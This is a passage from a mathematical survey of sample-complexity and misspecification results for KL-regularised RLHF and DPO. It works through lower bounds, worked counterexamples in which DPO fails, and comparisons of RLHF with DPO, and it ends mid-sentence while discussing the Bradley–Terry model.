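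With C = 10 and β = 0.1, the common response has reward 0.28, and the rare one succeeds 52.5% of the time in one problem and 47.5% in the other. If the data contain 1,000 observed rewards, about 100 are for the rare response, so its average has a standard error of 5 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two success rates. The best policy gives the rare response 56% of the time in the first problem and 44% in the second, and the learner has little basis for choosing between them.

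Whatever policy the learner returns, its regularised gaps in the two problems add up to at least δ²/(8β) when δ is at most 2β, and to at least 0.3δ when it is larger. With S prompts, each with its own unknown sign, a rare response gets about n/(SC) trials, so the data cannot reliably reveal a δ of about √(SC/n). Substituting this value gives a lower bound on the regularised gap of order

min{ SC/(βn), √(SC/n) }.

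Poor coverage multiplies the amount of data that any method needs. The lower-bound construction works when the coverage coefficient C is between 2 and e^(1/(4β)). Some upper limit on C is necessary because the KL penalty caps the best policy's probability ratio to the reference policy at e^(1/β).

The lower bound is for the worst-case problem, and Zhao and colleagues give an example to which it doesn't apply. Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the reward is linear in the features. The reference policy rarely gives the third response, while the best regularised policy gives it half the time, so the ratio of the two probabilities can be arbitrarily large. But the third response's reward is the sum of the other two, which can be estimated well from the data. The coefficient that accounts for this generalisation is at most 12 however rare the third response is.

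### The rate for finite problems

This construction has only two responses per prompt, so it says nothing about how the difficulty grows with A. Ji and colleagues settle that question up to logarithmic factors. With C as the largest probability ratio of the best regularised policy, the smallest worst-case regularised gap that any method can achieve is of order

- SAC/(βn) when β is at least √(SAC/n),
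- √(SAC/n) when β is smaller.

The pessimistic method described earlier, which subtracts a penalty for each response's uncertainty, achieves both rates, SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n). When β = √(SAC/n), both rates equal β. Reaching a gap of ε takes about SAC/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples, and the fast rate begins once ε is smaller than β.

The table shows the formulas for 1,000 prompts, 10 responses and C = 5, without constants and logarithms.

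| β | 5 million samples | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 |

Ten times as much data makes the gap ten times smaller at β = 0.1 but only about three times smaller at β = 0.01, where the fast rate starts at around 500 million samples.

The lower bounds are smaller than the formulas by a factor of log A in the fast regime and √(log A) in the slow one. The two theorems also don't cover a narrow range of sample sizes, which spans a factor of about seven when there are at least 65 responses. Ji and colleagues extend the result to this range by noting that a learner with more data can always discard some, so the suboptimality that is unavoidable at the upper end of the range is unavoidable throughout it.

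Two features of the setting limit how well the result applies to language models. The learner observes a noisy reward for each response rather than a preference between two responses. It also learns nothing about one response from another, so if A is the number of possible texts, the formulas would require an impractically large amount of data.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, extends the lower bound to multi-step problems in which the outcome of each step is random. Here K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective number of steps. For small ε, every method needs at least on the order of KCH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples on some problem, which is Ji and colleagues' formula with an extra factor of H³. Writing a single text doesn't involve this randomness, because the next state is just the text so far plus one token.

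### What makes the hard problems hard

Ji and colleagues use different hard problems in the two regimes. The problem for strong regularisation has one prompt and a reference policy that gives all A responses equally often. A fixed share of the responses, at most half, have reward 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, each with its own unknown sign, and the others have reward 1/2. The best regularised policy gives every response some probability and the better ones slightly more, so the learner has to get every sign right. Each response is tried about n/A times, so if Δ is about √(A/n), the learner gets a sizeable share of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign adds about Δ²/(βA) to the suboptimality, because the response has probability about 1/A and the loss is quadratic in the reward error. The total over all the wrong signs is about Δ²/β, or A/(βn).

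With weak regularisation, small errors across many responses matter less, and the learner mainly has to find good responses. The natural hard problem for this case has a single best response. It gives a bound of √(C/n), with no additional factor of A, the number of responses. If the reference policy is uniform, C is already close to A in this problem when β is small.

Ji and colleagues instead let a third of the responses be equally good and the rest slightly worse. A learner without a penalty could pick any one of the good responses, which would give a coverage coefficient of A. The best regularised policy spreads its probability over all the good ones, even for a very small β, so its coefficient is only 3. The problem is still hard, because swapping a good response with a bad one changes the data very little but turns a correct choice into a mistake. Averaging over all such swaps shows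 that any learner picks a bad response with at least constant probability, so its suboptimality is about √(A/n). Additional prompts and an uneven reference policy add the factors S and C in both regimes.

### Lower bounds for comparisons

Zhao and colleagues also state a lower bound for preference data under the Bradley–Terry model. For a sufficiently small target gap ε, every method needs at least of order

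C · log N / (βε)

comparisons on some problem, where N measures the size of the reward class and C may be as large as e^(1/(2β))/2. The dependence on β, C and ε is the same as for observed rewards.

In the earlier pair of problems, only comparisons between the rare and the common response carry information. When the reference policy generates both responses, these make up about 2/C of the data, or 18% for C = 10. A single comparison also gives less information than an observed reward. The variance of the estimated reward difference is at least about 4 divided by the number of informative comparisons, which is 22/n here. If the learner instead observed a success or failure for each response, the variance of the rare response's estimated reward would be about 2.5/n. By this rough calculation, the learner needs about nine times as many comparisons as observed rewards in this example, but the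 dependence on n and C hardly changes.

Zhao and colleagues consider their pessimistic method nearly optimal for comparisons because the lower bound matches an upper bound that contains C. But the printed proof of that upper bound only covers a different coefficient, so the match is less complete than they suggest.

For strongly convex penalties such as chi-squared, the corresponding lower bound is of order log N/(αβε), where α is the curvature of the penalty. It applies to both observed rewards and comparisons. The bound matches the upper bound described earlier and also contains no coverage coefficient, so the coefficient's absence from the upper bound is not an artefact of the proof. The hard problem for observed rewards has two equally common responses per prompt, with slightly different rewards.

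All these results concern the regularised gap. For the reward gap, Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for linear rewards already shows that no method can beat the 1/√n rate in general.

### An example in which DPO fails

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses to show that DPO can fail even when the data are good enough for another method to succeed. The problem has two candidate reward functions, and its reference probabilities depend on the number of comparisons n.

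| Response | Reference probability | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r₁ is the true reward. The two functions differ only on a₁ and a₂, so if neither response appears in the data, both functions fit it equally well and maximum likelihood may select r₂. A learner that broke the tie the other way would make the same mistake whenever r₂ was the truth. The n comparisons contain 2n responses, and the probability that a₁ and a₂ are both missing is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is 6% for n = 2 and rises towards 13.5% for large n. (The printed proof counts one response per comparison, but its figure of 6% still holds.)

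No method can hope to find a₁ from such data. A reasonable aim is to do as well as always answering a₀, which has a reward of 1/2 and a coverage coefficient of 2. DPO with the fitted reward r₂ gives the responses probabilities in proportion to

- a₀: (1/2) · e^(1/(2β)),
- a₂: (1/(2n)) · e^(1/β),
- a₁ and a₃ together: (n − 1)/(2n).

The odds of a₂ against a₀ are therefore e^(1/(2β))/n. At β = 1/(2 log n) the odds are even, so DPO gives the worthless response a₂ about half the time, and its loss relative to a₀ is about 1/4. For smaller β the loss rises towards 1/2. In this range of β, more comparisons don't help because the probabilities of a₁ and a₂ shrink as n grows.

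χPO fits the same wrong reward but limits how far the policy can follow it. Its ratio for a₂ is at most 1 + 1/β, so a₂ has a probability of at most (1 + 1/β)/(2n). With β = 1/√n, this is about 1/(2√n). The table compares the two methods for n = 10,000, where the threshold 1/(2 log n) is about 0.054. The loss is the reward gap to a₀ when the learner has selected r₂.

| β | DPO: probability of a₂ | DPO: loss | χPO: probability of a₂ | χPO: loss |
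|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.19 |

Huang and colleagues connect the example to the observation that, in practice, DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses during training. At β = 0.05, the probability of a₀ falls from 50% to 31% and that of a₃ from about 50% to almost zero. These are the only two responses in the data, and the probability they lose goes to an unseen one. This happens because the class has only two candidates and each gives a high reward to some unseen response, so a learner that assumed nothing about the rewards of unseen responses wouldn't make this mistake.

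### Extending the failure to larger β

The example is limited, because with one prompt a careful choice of β prevents DPO from failing. In the table, DPO loses only about 0.01, or 1/√n, at β = 1/log n, which is 0.109 here. The odds of a₂ and of each other zero-reward response against a₀ are then 1/√n, so the loss is of the same order as the guarantee for χPO.

The appendix rules out this escape by adding a second prompt, equally likely and with the same reference probabilities. On this prompt, a₀ has a small reward ζ = log 2/(2 log n) and the others have zero. Both candidate reward functions agree on these values, so the learner makes no reward error here. A large β still causes a loss, because it keeps the policy from favouring a₀ strongly enough. DPO chooses a₀ with probability σ(ζ/β) on the new prompt. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), then ζ/β is at most log 2 and this probability is at most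 2/3. The policy therefore loses at least ζ/3 on this prompt, which adds at least log 2/(12 log n) to the average loss over the two prompts.

For a smaller β, DPO still loses a constant amount on the original prompt. So for every β, DPO fails on one of the two prompts, and its loss is at least of order 1/log n with probability at least 6%. On the same problem, χPO with β of order 1/√n loses at most of order 1/√n.

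The slower decay of log 2/(12 log n) compared with 1/√n isn't visible at n = 10,000, where the values are 0.006 and 0.01. At 100 million comparisons they are 0.003 and 0.0001. The small reward ζ depends on n, so the argument uses a different problem for each sample size. It doesn't show that DPO fails on a fixed problem as the data grow.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

One proposed remedy is to add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for giving the reference policy's own responses a high probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* derives this from a game between the learner and an adversary. The learner picks a policy π, and the adversary picks a reward r from the class to make the following as small as possible:

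α · ( E_(a∼π, b∼ref)[r(x,a) − r(x,b)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r).

L(r) is the average logistic loss of r on the comparisons, and α sets how much the policy's score counts relative to the fit. The policy that does best against this adversary has the 1/√n guarantee described earlier.

The game is hard to solve for a language model, so the derivation reverses the order. It first finds the best policy for each reward and then chooses the reward. The best policy π_r has the familiar closed form, so we can write r as β log(π_r/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The expression in brackets then collapses to −β · E_ref[log(π_r/π_ref)], since the reward and penalty terms for π_r cancel. What remains is to find the policy in the class that minimises

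DPO loss − αβ · E_ref[ log π(a|x) ].

The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on the reference policy's responses. Up to a constant, it equals αβ KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the usual penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Reversing the order is harmless if the reward class is convex, meaning the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Linear functions satisfy this condition, but neural networks generally do not.

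The class in the example above contains only r₁ and r₂, so it is not convex. Their policies are identical except that a₁ and a₂ are swapped, and the reference policy gives those two responses equally often. Both policies therefore have the same supervised loss, and the tie remains for every α. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined method fails on the two-prompt problem in the same way as DPO, which is the combined method with α = 0.

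The original game does not have this problem. If the learner moves its probability to a₂, the adversary chooses r₁, under which a₂ is worthless. A policy that mixes a₁ and a₂ equally would be safe but would have a larger penalty than staying with a₀.

In the one-prompt example, the simple loss no longer fails if the average of r₁ and r₂ is added to the class. This average fits the data as well as r₁ and r₂ do, and gives a₀, a₁ and a₂ a reward of 1/2 each. By symmetry and convexity, its supervised loss is lower than that of r₁ or r₂, so the learner selects it for any positive α. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the resulting policy answers a₀ more than 99.9% of the time. Under plain DPO, all three candidates would still tie.

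### Whether a KL penalty is enough

Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, while *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* concludes that ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty is enough, without pessimism. Both support their conclusions with theorems, which do not conflict.

The results differ mainly in which gap they bound. Huang and colleagues aim for a small reward gap, while the greedy bound concerns the regularised gap at a fixed β. In the one-prompt example with n = 10,000 and β = 0.5, the learner that selects the wrong reward has a regularised gap of only about 0.0002, so its policy is nearly optimal if the penalised score is the true objective. Its reward gap to a₀ is 0.13, nearly all of it due to the penalty itself.

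They also treat the factor e^(1/β) differently. When β is fixed, the factor is constant and the greedy bound falls like 1/n. But making the reward gap small requires shrinking β as the data grow. At the threshold β = 1/(2 log n), the factor equals n² and the greedy bound is useless. The failure there is real, since the regularised gap in the example is about 0.69 at β = 0.05.

The two theorems are consistent. If β = 2/log n, then e^(1/β) = √n, and for a fixed reward class the greedy bound on the regularised gap is of order log n/√n. The reward gap exceeds the regularised gap by at most β times the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy, so it is at most of order 1/log n for any comparator within a fixed divergence. Huang and colleagues' example proves that DPO can't do better than order 1/log n in the worst case. An ordinary KL penalty therefore controls the reward gap, but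 the bound shrinks so slowly that squaring the number of comparisons only halves it.

*Greedy Sampling* left open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The coverage lower bounds partly answer this. If nothing limits C, the hard problem for comparisons can have C = e^(1/(2β))/2, and every method then needs a number of comparisons that grows exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.05, this C is about 11,000. Pessimism can't remove the exponential factor in the worst case, but the amount of data it needs depends on the actual coverage, which may be far better.

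Liu shows that a method without pessimism can miss this advantage. In the example, which involves one decision, a common action has half the reference probability and succeeds 75% of the time. A very large number of rare actions, about as many as there are observed decisions, share the other half, and each succeeds 50% of the time. Success leads to a state that gives a reward at every later step, and failure leads to one that gives none.

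A plug-in learner estimates each action's success rate from the data and computes the best regularised policy for those estimates. About 15% of the rare actions appear exactly once and happen to succeed, so their estimated success rate is 100%. When β is 0.025 times the value of a success, the learned policy gives these actions together over a thousand times the probability of the common one, and it succeeds about half the time instead of three quarters. Liu proves that the expected regularised gap is at least 9% of the value of a success when β, measured in the same units, is below a limit of order 1/log n. The coverage coefficient, summed over all actions, stays below 6, and the loss of a pessimistic method tends to zero.

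Liu's example shows that the plug-in method can fail even when the score includes the penalty and the best regularised policy is well covered. Song and colleagues had conjectured a failure of this kind. The example uses observed outcomes rather than preferences, and it does not show that plug-in methods fail at larger β. Liu considers it unknown whether pessimism is needed at larger β in problems with many steps.

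Together, the results support plain KL regularisation when β stays well above 1/log n and the developer accepts the penalty as part of the goal. With a smaller β, the guarantee requires pessimism or a stronger penalty.

### What fresh comparisons change

All these lower bounds assume that the data come from a fixed reference policy. They do not apply to a learner that can request comparisons between its own current responses, because it collects data on the responses its fitted reward has led it to produce.

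In the four-response example with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the misled DPO policy gives a₂ 69% of the time and a₀ 31%. If people compare pairs of fresh responses from this policy, 43% of the pairs contain one of each. Under the true reward, a₂ wins 38% of these mixed comparisons, while the fitted reward predicts 62%. About 85 mixed comparisons are enough to detect the error with 99% confidence, which takes roughly 200 new labels. The reference policy produces this pair only once in 20,000 comparisons, so collecting 85 of them would take about 1.7 million labels.

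The new labels also let the learner do better than a₀. Once they rule out r₂, only r₁ remains, and the next policy chooses a₁ 69% of the time. That policy's expected reward is about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for a₀. No method could compete with a₁ using only the fixed data.

Bounds for repeated data collection therefore have no coverage coefficient C. Ji and colleagues cite a near-optimal bound for A responses with observed rewards, in which the regularised gaps over T rounds sum to at most about A · log²T/β or √(AT), whichever is smaller. When the first term is smaller, the average gap per round is at most about A/(βT), up to logarithms.

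Fresh responses correct overestimates of reward more readily than underestimates. If the fitted reward is too high on some response, the policy gives that response often and the labels show the mistake. If it is too low, the policy avoids the response, so the mistake may never be corrected. Guarantees for online learning therefore often use optimism, which favours responses that might be good. Huang and colleagues point to an online method that subtracts the supervised term from the DPO objective instead of adding it. This method has guarantees for general policy classes and does not need the convexity condition.

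The new responses also have to come from the updated policy. Liu cites a result that a learner that draws fresh samples only from the reference policy and makes only a constant number of reward queries can need exponentially many samples in the number of steps.

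## When the reward or policy class is too small

Nearly every upper bound so far assumes that the reward or policy class is realisable. Real models are unlikely to satisfy this exactly. If the class is too small, the learner settles on a wrong candidate as the data accumulate, and the bound needs a term for the remaining loss. Published results differ on whether RLHF or DPO loses more.

### An approximation term in the bound

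Nika and colleagues study rewards that are linear in d_R known features, and log-linear policies π_θ(a|x) ∝ exp(⟨θ, ψ(x,a)⟩), where ψ(x,a) is a vector of d_P features. They bound the reward gap to the best policy π_opt. As in the earlier bounds, the reward gap exceeds the regularised gap by at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref), and this excess is called the regularisation discrepancy.

The regularised gap then splits into a statistical term and a misspecification term. Without logarithms and coverage factors, the three parts are as follows.

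| Part of the reward gap | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation discrepancy | at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) | at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) |
| Statistical error | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Misspecification | 2ε_app | the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β·KL(π_θ*‖π_β) |

Here ε_app is the best linear reward's largest error over all prompt-response pairs, and π_θ* is the best log-linear policy.

If rewards and policies use the same features and both classes are correct, RLHF and DPO maximise the same likelihood, with βθ in place of the reward coefficients, and so return the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this case. The two formulas then bound the same number, even though DPO's statistical term is smaller than RLHF's when β is large and larger when β is small. With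 4,096 features of each kind and 100,000 comparisons, RLHF's term is 0.20, while DPO's is 0.08 at β = 0.5 and 0.41 at β = 0.1.

The term 2ε_app comes from scoring policies with a slightly wrong reward. Replacing the true reward with a linear one that is within ε_app of it everywhere changes any policy's expected reward by at most ε_app. This can lower the comparator's expected reward and raise the learned policy's, so even a policy that maximises the linear reward perfectly can have a true expected reward up to 2ε_app below the comparator's. This term doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so more data can't remove it.

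The quadratic expansion from the fast-rate proofs also bounds the regularised gap at a fixed β. An error between −ε_app and ε_app has variance at most ε_app², so the best regularised policy for the linear reward has a regularised gap of at most ε_app²/(2β). For ε_app = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 at β = 0.05, while the 2ε_app bound is 0.2.

Both limits assume that training finds the linear reward that is close to the true reward everywhere. Maximum likelihood instead finds the one that best predicts the sampled comparisons, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 600 words, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. A line that starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.1 per 100 words is within 0.1 of all three. But if almost all comparisons are between the two shorter answers, maximum likelihood fits a line that rises by 0.1 per 100 words, which gives the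 longest and worst answer the highest reward. With a weak penalty, the learner then loses 0.5 in true reward, although 2ε_app is only 0.2. Nika and colleagues carry their statistical bound over from the realisable case, where the data follow a reward in the class, so the theorem seems to need a further condition on the data.

### The assumption behind DPO's advantage

DPO's alternative misspecification term is proportional to β. Nika and colleagues point out that this term shrinks as n grows if β is of order 1/√n and KL(π_θ*‖π_β) stays bounded. They conclude that DPO can avoid an error that RLHF can't, because DPO never fits a reward model.

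This conclusion relies on the policy class, because the theorem assumes that the best regularised policy π_β is log-linear. The reward class is wrong, but DPO doesn't use it. Under the theorem's assumption, π_θ* equals π_β, so the KL divergence is zero and DPO has no misspecification.

Nika and colleagues also describe π_θ* as the best log-linear fit to π_β, which suggests that the misspecification term, β·KL(π_θ*‖π_β), covers policy classes that don't contain π_β. In such a class, the term is the regularised gap of the best log-linear policy, and it need not shrink with β. For example, suppose a class gives responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and C has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. No policy in the class gives C more than a third of the time, so the best one is the reference policy. The misspecification term rises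 from 0.12 at β = 1 to 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 0.66 at β = 0.01, because the KL divergence grows by a larger factor than β shrinks.

### Four combinations of reward and policy class

Shi and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so misspecification is the only source of error. They measure performance by the penalised score J_β. Several of their constructions use the same small problem, in which A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0 and the reference policy is uniform. The features of C lie halfway between those of A and B, so in the restricted reward class the reward of C is always the average of the other two. In the restricted policy class, the log probability of C is likewise the average of those of A and B. This is the policy class from the last example.

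People are indifferent between A and B and prefer both to C. A reward function that gives C the average of the rewards for A and B can't represent these preferences, and the best fit to the comparisons is a tie between all three. The table shows the consequences at β = 0.1.

| Restricted class | RLHF's penalised score | DPO's penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policies only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
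| Rewards only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A score of 0.67 means that the policy has not moved from the reference and still outputs C a third of the time. When only the policy class is restricted, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches the class for the policy with the highest score. That policy puts almost all its probability on either A or B. DPO instead fits all the reward differences at once, and the best fit in the class is the reference policy.

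The order in the middle rows holds in general. If the reward class is correct, RLHF returns the best policy in the policy class, so DPO can't do better. If the policy class contains the best regularised policy, DPO returns it, so RLHF can't do better. When both classes are wrong but describe the same set of rewards, the two methods fit the same reward and return the same policy.

If both classes are wrong in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can score higher. In one construction, the reward class contains a single function, which ranks A above C and C above B. RLHF follows it and scores 0.73, ahead of DPO's 0.67, because its policy happens to give C less often. In another, adding another function to the reward class makes RLHF score lower than DPO, but by less than 0.00001. These constructions don't show how large the differences usually are.

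Shi and colleagues also bound the regularised gap of DPO by the largest error in its implicit reward differences over all pairs of responses. The same bound holds for RLHF with the fitted reward in place of the implicit one, plus a term for how badly the policy class represents the fitted reward. If the fitted reward is within ε_app of the true one everywhere, its differences are off by at most 2ε_app, which recovers Nika and colleagues' term.

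Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) follow the same pattern. RLHF did better than an online version of DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. In that test, RLHF used the model that defined the true reward, so it didn't have to learn a reward from comparisons. RLHF did worse than online DPO when only the reward model's last layers could be trained.

### Whether fresh comparisons repair a wrong class

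Online DPO collects new comparisons between responses from the current policy. Shi and colleagues show that this can fail to help when the policy class is too small, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's gradient approximate the gradient of the penalised score. The approximation is good only when the implicit reward is already close to the true reward.

In one example, the rewards of A, B and C are 12, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2. The best policy in the class scores 9.9, while both DPO and online DPO stay at the reference policy, which scores 8. Whenever the policy starts to favour A, comparisons with the equally good B move it back towards the reference policy.

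If the rewards are 24, 12 and 0 instead, ordinary online DPO does help. A policy in the class can raise A above C only by putting B below C, which contradicts people's preference for B over C. With data from the reference policy, this conflict limits how far DPO favours A, and the policy scores 15.6. RLHF with an equally restricted reward model and the same data would also score 15.6. In online DPO, comparisons between B and C become rare as the policy gives A more often, so the policy moves to the edge of the class and scores 20.3.

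### A simple reward with a complicated policy

A correct policy class can still be harder to learn than a correct reward class, because a language model writes one token at a time. The best regularised policy gives each next token a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward of the whole response. For earlier tokens,

q = β log E_ref[ exp(q_next/β) ],

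where the average is over the reference policy's next token. A DPO policy has to represent q at every position, while a reward model only has to score the finished text.

Shi and colleagues build a problem with two-token responses to show that this can cost data. The reward depends on only k of the d features of the first token, plus a known function of both tokens. The policy's weights for the first token must also account for the likely value of the second token, which depends on all d features. The mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the data is then of order

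- k log d/n for a reward model with at most k non-zero weights,
- d/n for DPO, and no estimator of the policy's weights can improve this rate in the worst case.

The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d² log d. The upper bound for the reward model assumes a search over all sets of k features, which is impractical for large d. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but the proven bound on its error is of order √(k log d/n). At the sample sizes the lower bound covers, that bound is larger than d/n, so the result doesn't prove an advantage for the practical method.

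The proven advantage is also modest at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights are enough for an effective reward model. At those levels, with 4,096 features, k log d is 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d. If we ignore constants, the bounds on the final policy's regularised gap separate the methods only when k is below d/(log d)², or about 59 features. On a safety dataset, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when samples were few, which agrees with the direction of the theory.

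### How the choice of pairs can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine which wrong policy DPO selects when the policy class is too small. With unlimited labels, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n_ab · KL( true win probability ‖ fitted win probability ),

where the sum is over pairs of responses and n_ab is the number of comparisons between a and b. If the true reward is in the class, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise some divergences must stay positive, and the counts determine which ones.

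The example uses the same policy class, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1 for A, B and C. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best response. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Any policy in the class that makes A more likely than C therefore makes C more likely than B.

Suppose almost all comparisons are between A and C. People choose A over C 73% of the time, so DPO raises θ to match this, which lowers the probability of B. The table gives the solutions for β = 1. In the mostly A–C data, 90% of the comparisons are between A and C, and each other pair makes up 5%.

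| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, mostly A–C pairs | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same policy class | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Best regularised policy without a restriction | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

When most of the pairs compare A with C, DPO ranks A above B although people prefer B to A, and the trained policy is worse than the reference. If the other two pairs are equally common, this reversal begins once A–C pairs make up about 65% of the data. Collecting more data with the same mix of pairs doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited labels.

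RLHF with the true reward can't make the policy worse than the reference in this way. The reference policy is in the class and has no penalty, so any policy with a higher penalised score than the reference must also have a higher reward. This protection is lost if the reward model has the same restriction, because it would fit the same implicit reward from the A–C data and RLHF would return the same bad policy as DPO.

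The reversal also depends on how developers collect the pairs. If both responses come independently from the uniform reference policy, all three pairs are equally common, and DPO moves in the right direction. Theorems that assume such data exclude this example but not Shi and colleagues' example, in which DPO fails to improve on the reference even though all pairs are equally common.

### Auxiliary variables

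Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO that makes the fit independent of the pair counts. It is based on how RLHF behaves when β is large and the policy moves only slightly. The change in expected reward is then nearly linear in the parameters and the penalty is nearly quadratic, so the best step depends on the reward only through the average

E_ref[ r(x,a) · ∇log π_ref(a|x) ],

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Adding an offset δ(x,a) to the reward changes nothing if the same average for δ is zero. AuxDPO adds such an offset to the implicit reward and fits it together with the policy. The offset accounts for the part of people's preferences that a small change in the policy can't follow.

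In the example, the condition forces A and B to have the same offset. If that offset is 1.5 and C's is 0, then βθ = −0.5 gives implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. All the win probabilities are then correct, so the solution is the same for every mix of pairs. At β = 1, the policy produces B 51% of the time and has an expected reward of 1.20.

This is still below RLHF's 1.42 because the guarantee holds only for sufficiently large β. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and RLHF gives about −1. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053, but both policies stay so close to the reference that their expected reward is only about 1.02.

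With a finite dataset, AuxDPO fits one offset for each of the 2n responses and adds a penalty for violating the condition. If the model has many more parameters than the data has responses, the gradients of those responses will often be linearly independent, and then only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The penalty allows nonzero offsets, but the theory for the unlimited-data case no longer explains their effect.

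AuxDPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO when Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They didn't compare these models with one trained by RLHF, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO came closer to RLHF's policy than DPO did.

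### Bounds for online learning with a wrong reward class

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, add an explicit approximation term to the fast-rate bounds for online learning. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, gives a response and observes a noisy reward. Let ζ be the worst-case error of the best candidate reward, the same quantity as ε_app. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised gaps over all rounds sum to at most order

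(1/β) · [ D log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ].

N is the number of candidate rewards. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidates that agree on past data can still disagree about a new response.

Dividing by T gives the average gap per round. The statistical part shrinks like (log T)/T, but a term of order ζ²/β remains, which has the same form as the quadratic limit derived above. Ignoring constants, an error of ζ = 0.1 adds 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.2 at β = 0.05. Online data therefore don't remove the approximation error, and a weaker penalty makes this bound worse.

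The learner fits a reward by least squares, then adds an uncertainty bonus and ζ so that the result overestimates the true reward even though the class is wrong. This requires knowing ζ. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the method with a range of values and selecting among them. For problems with H steps, their bound multiplies the statistical part by H² and the misspecification part by H³.

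Surprisingly, D doesn't multiply the misspecification term as well. In the example with answers of different lengths, a reward that fits the observed responses can be much less accurate on a new one, and a learner may encounter several such cases. The result applies only to observed rewards, and Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work.

### Which assumption decides the comparison

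Nika and colleagues' result favours DPO because it assumes a correct policy class, while Gopalan and colleagues' favours RLHF because it assumes an accurate reward model. Neither assumption is safe for language models. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, which makes an inaccurate reward more likely. Shi and colleagues mention a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. But the policy has the harder target, since it has to represent the expected value of unfinished text. Shi and colleagues expect this difficulty to matter more in practice than the reward model's size, which would favour RLHF, but that is a judgement about typical rewards and doesn't follow from their theorems.

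Good coverage is enough for DPO only if the policy class is also realisable. With a realisable class, the all-policy bound guarantees that DPO's regularised gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Gopalan and colleagues give an example without realisability in which DPO can end up worse than the reference, even though no policy gives any response more than three times as often as the reference does.

For online DPO, the outcome depends on whether the improved policy stops producing the pairs that the class can't fit.

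## When preferences do not follow the assumed model

If a class of rewards is too small, a larger one can remove the error, because some reward still explains people's choices. But no class is large enough if the Bradley–Terry model itself is wrong, and more comparisons then only bring the learner closer to the best-fitting reward, which still does not describe people's choices correctly.

### How Bradley–Terry can fail

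Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. The log odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C must therefore equal the log odds of preferring A to C.

A cycle violates this rule. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, so that the log odds are 1 each time. A reward would have to satisfy

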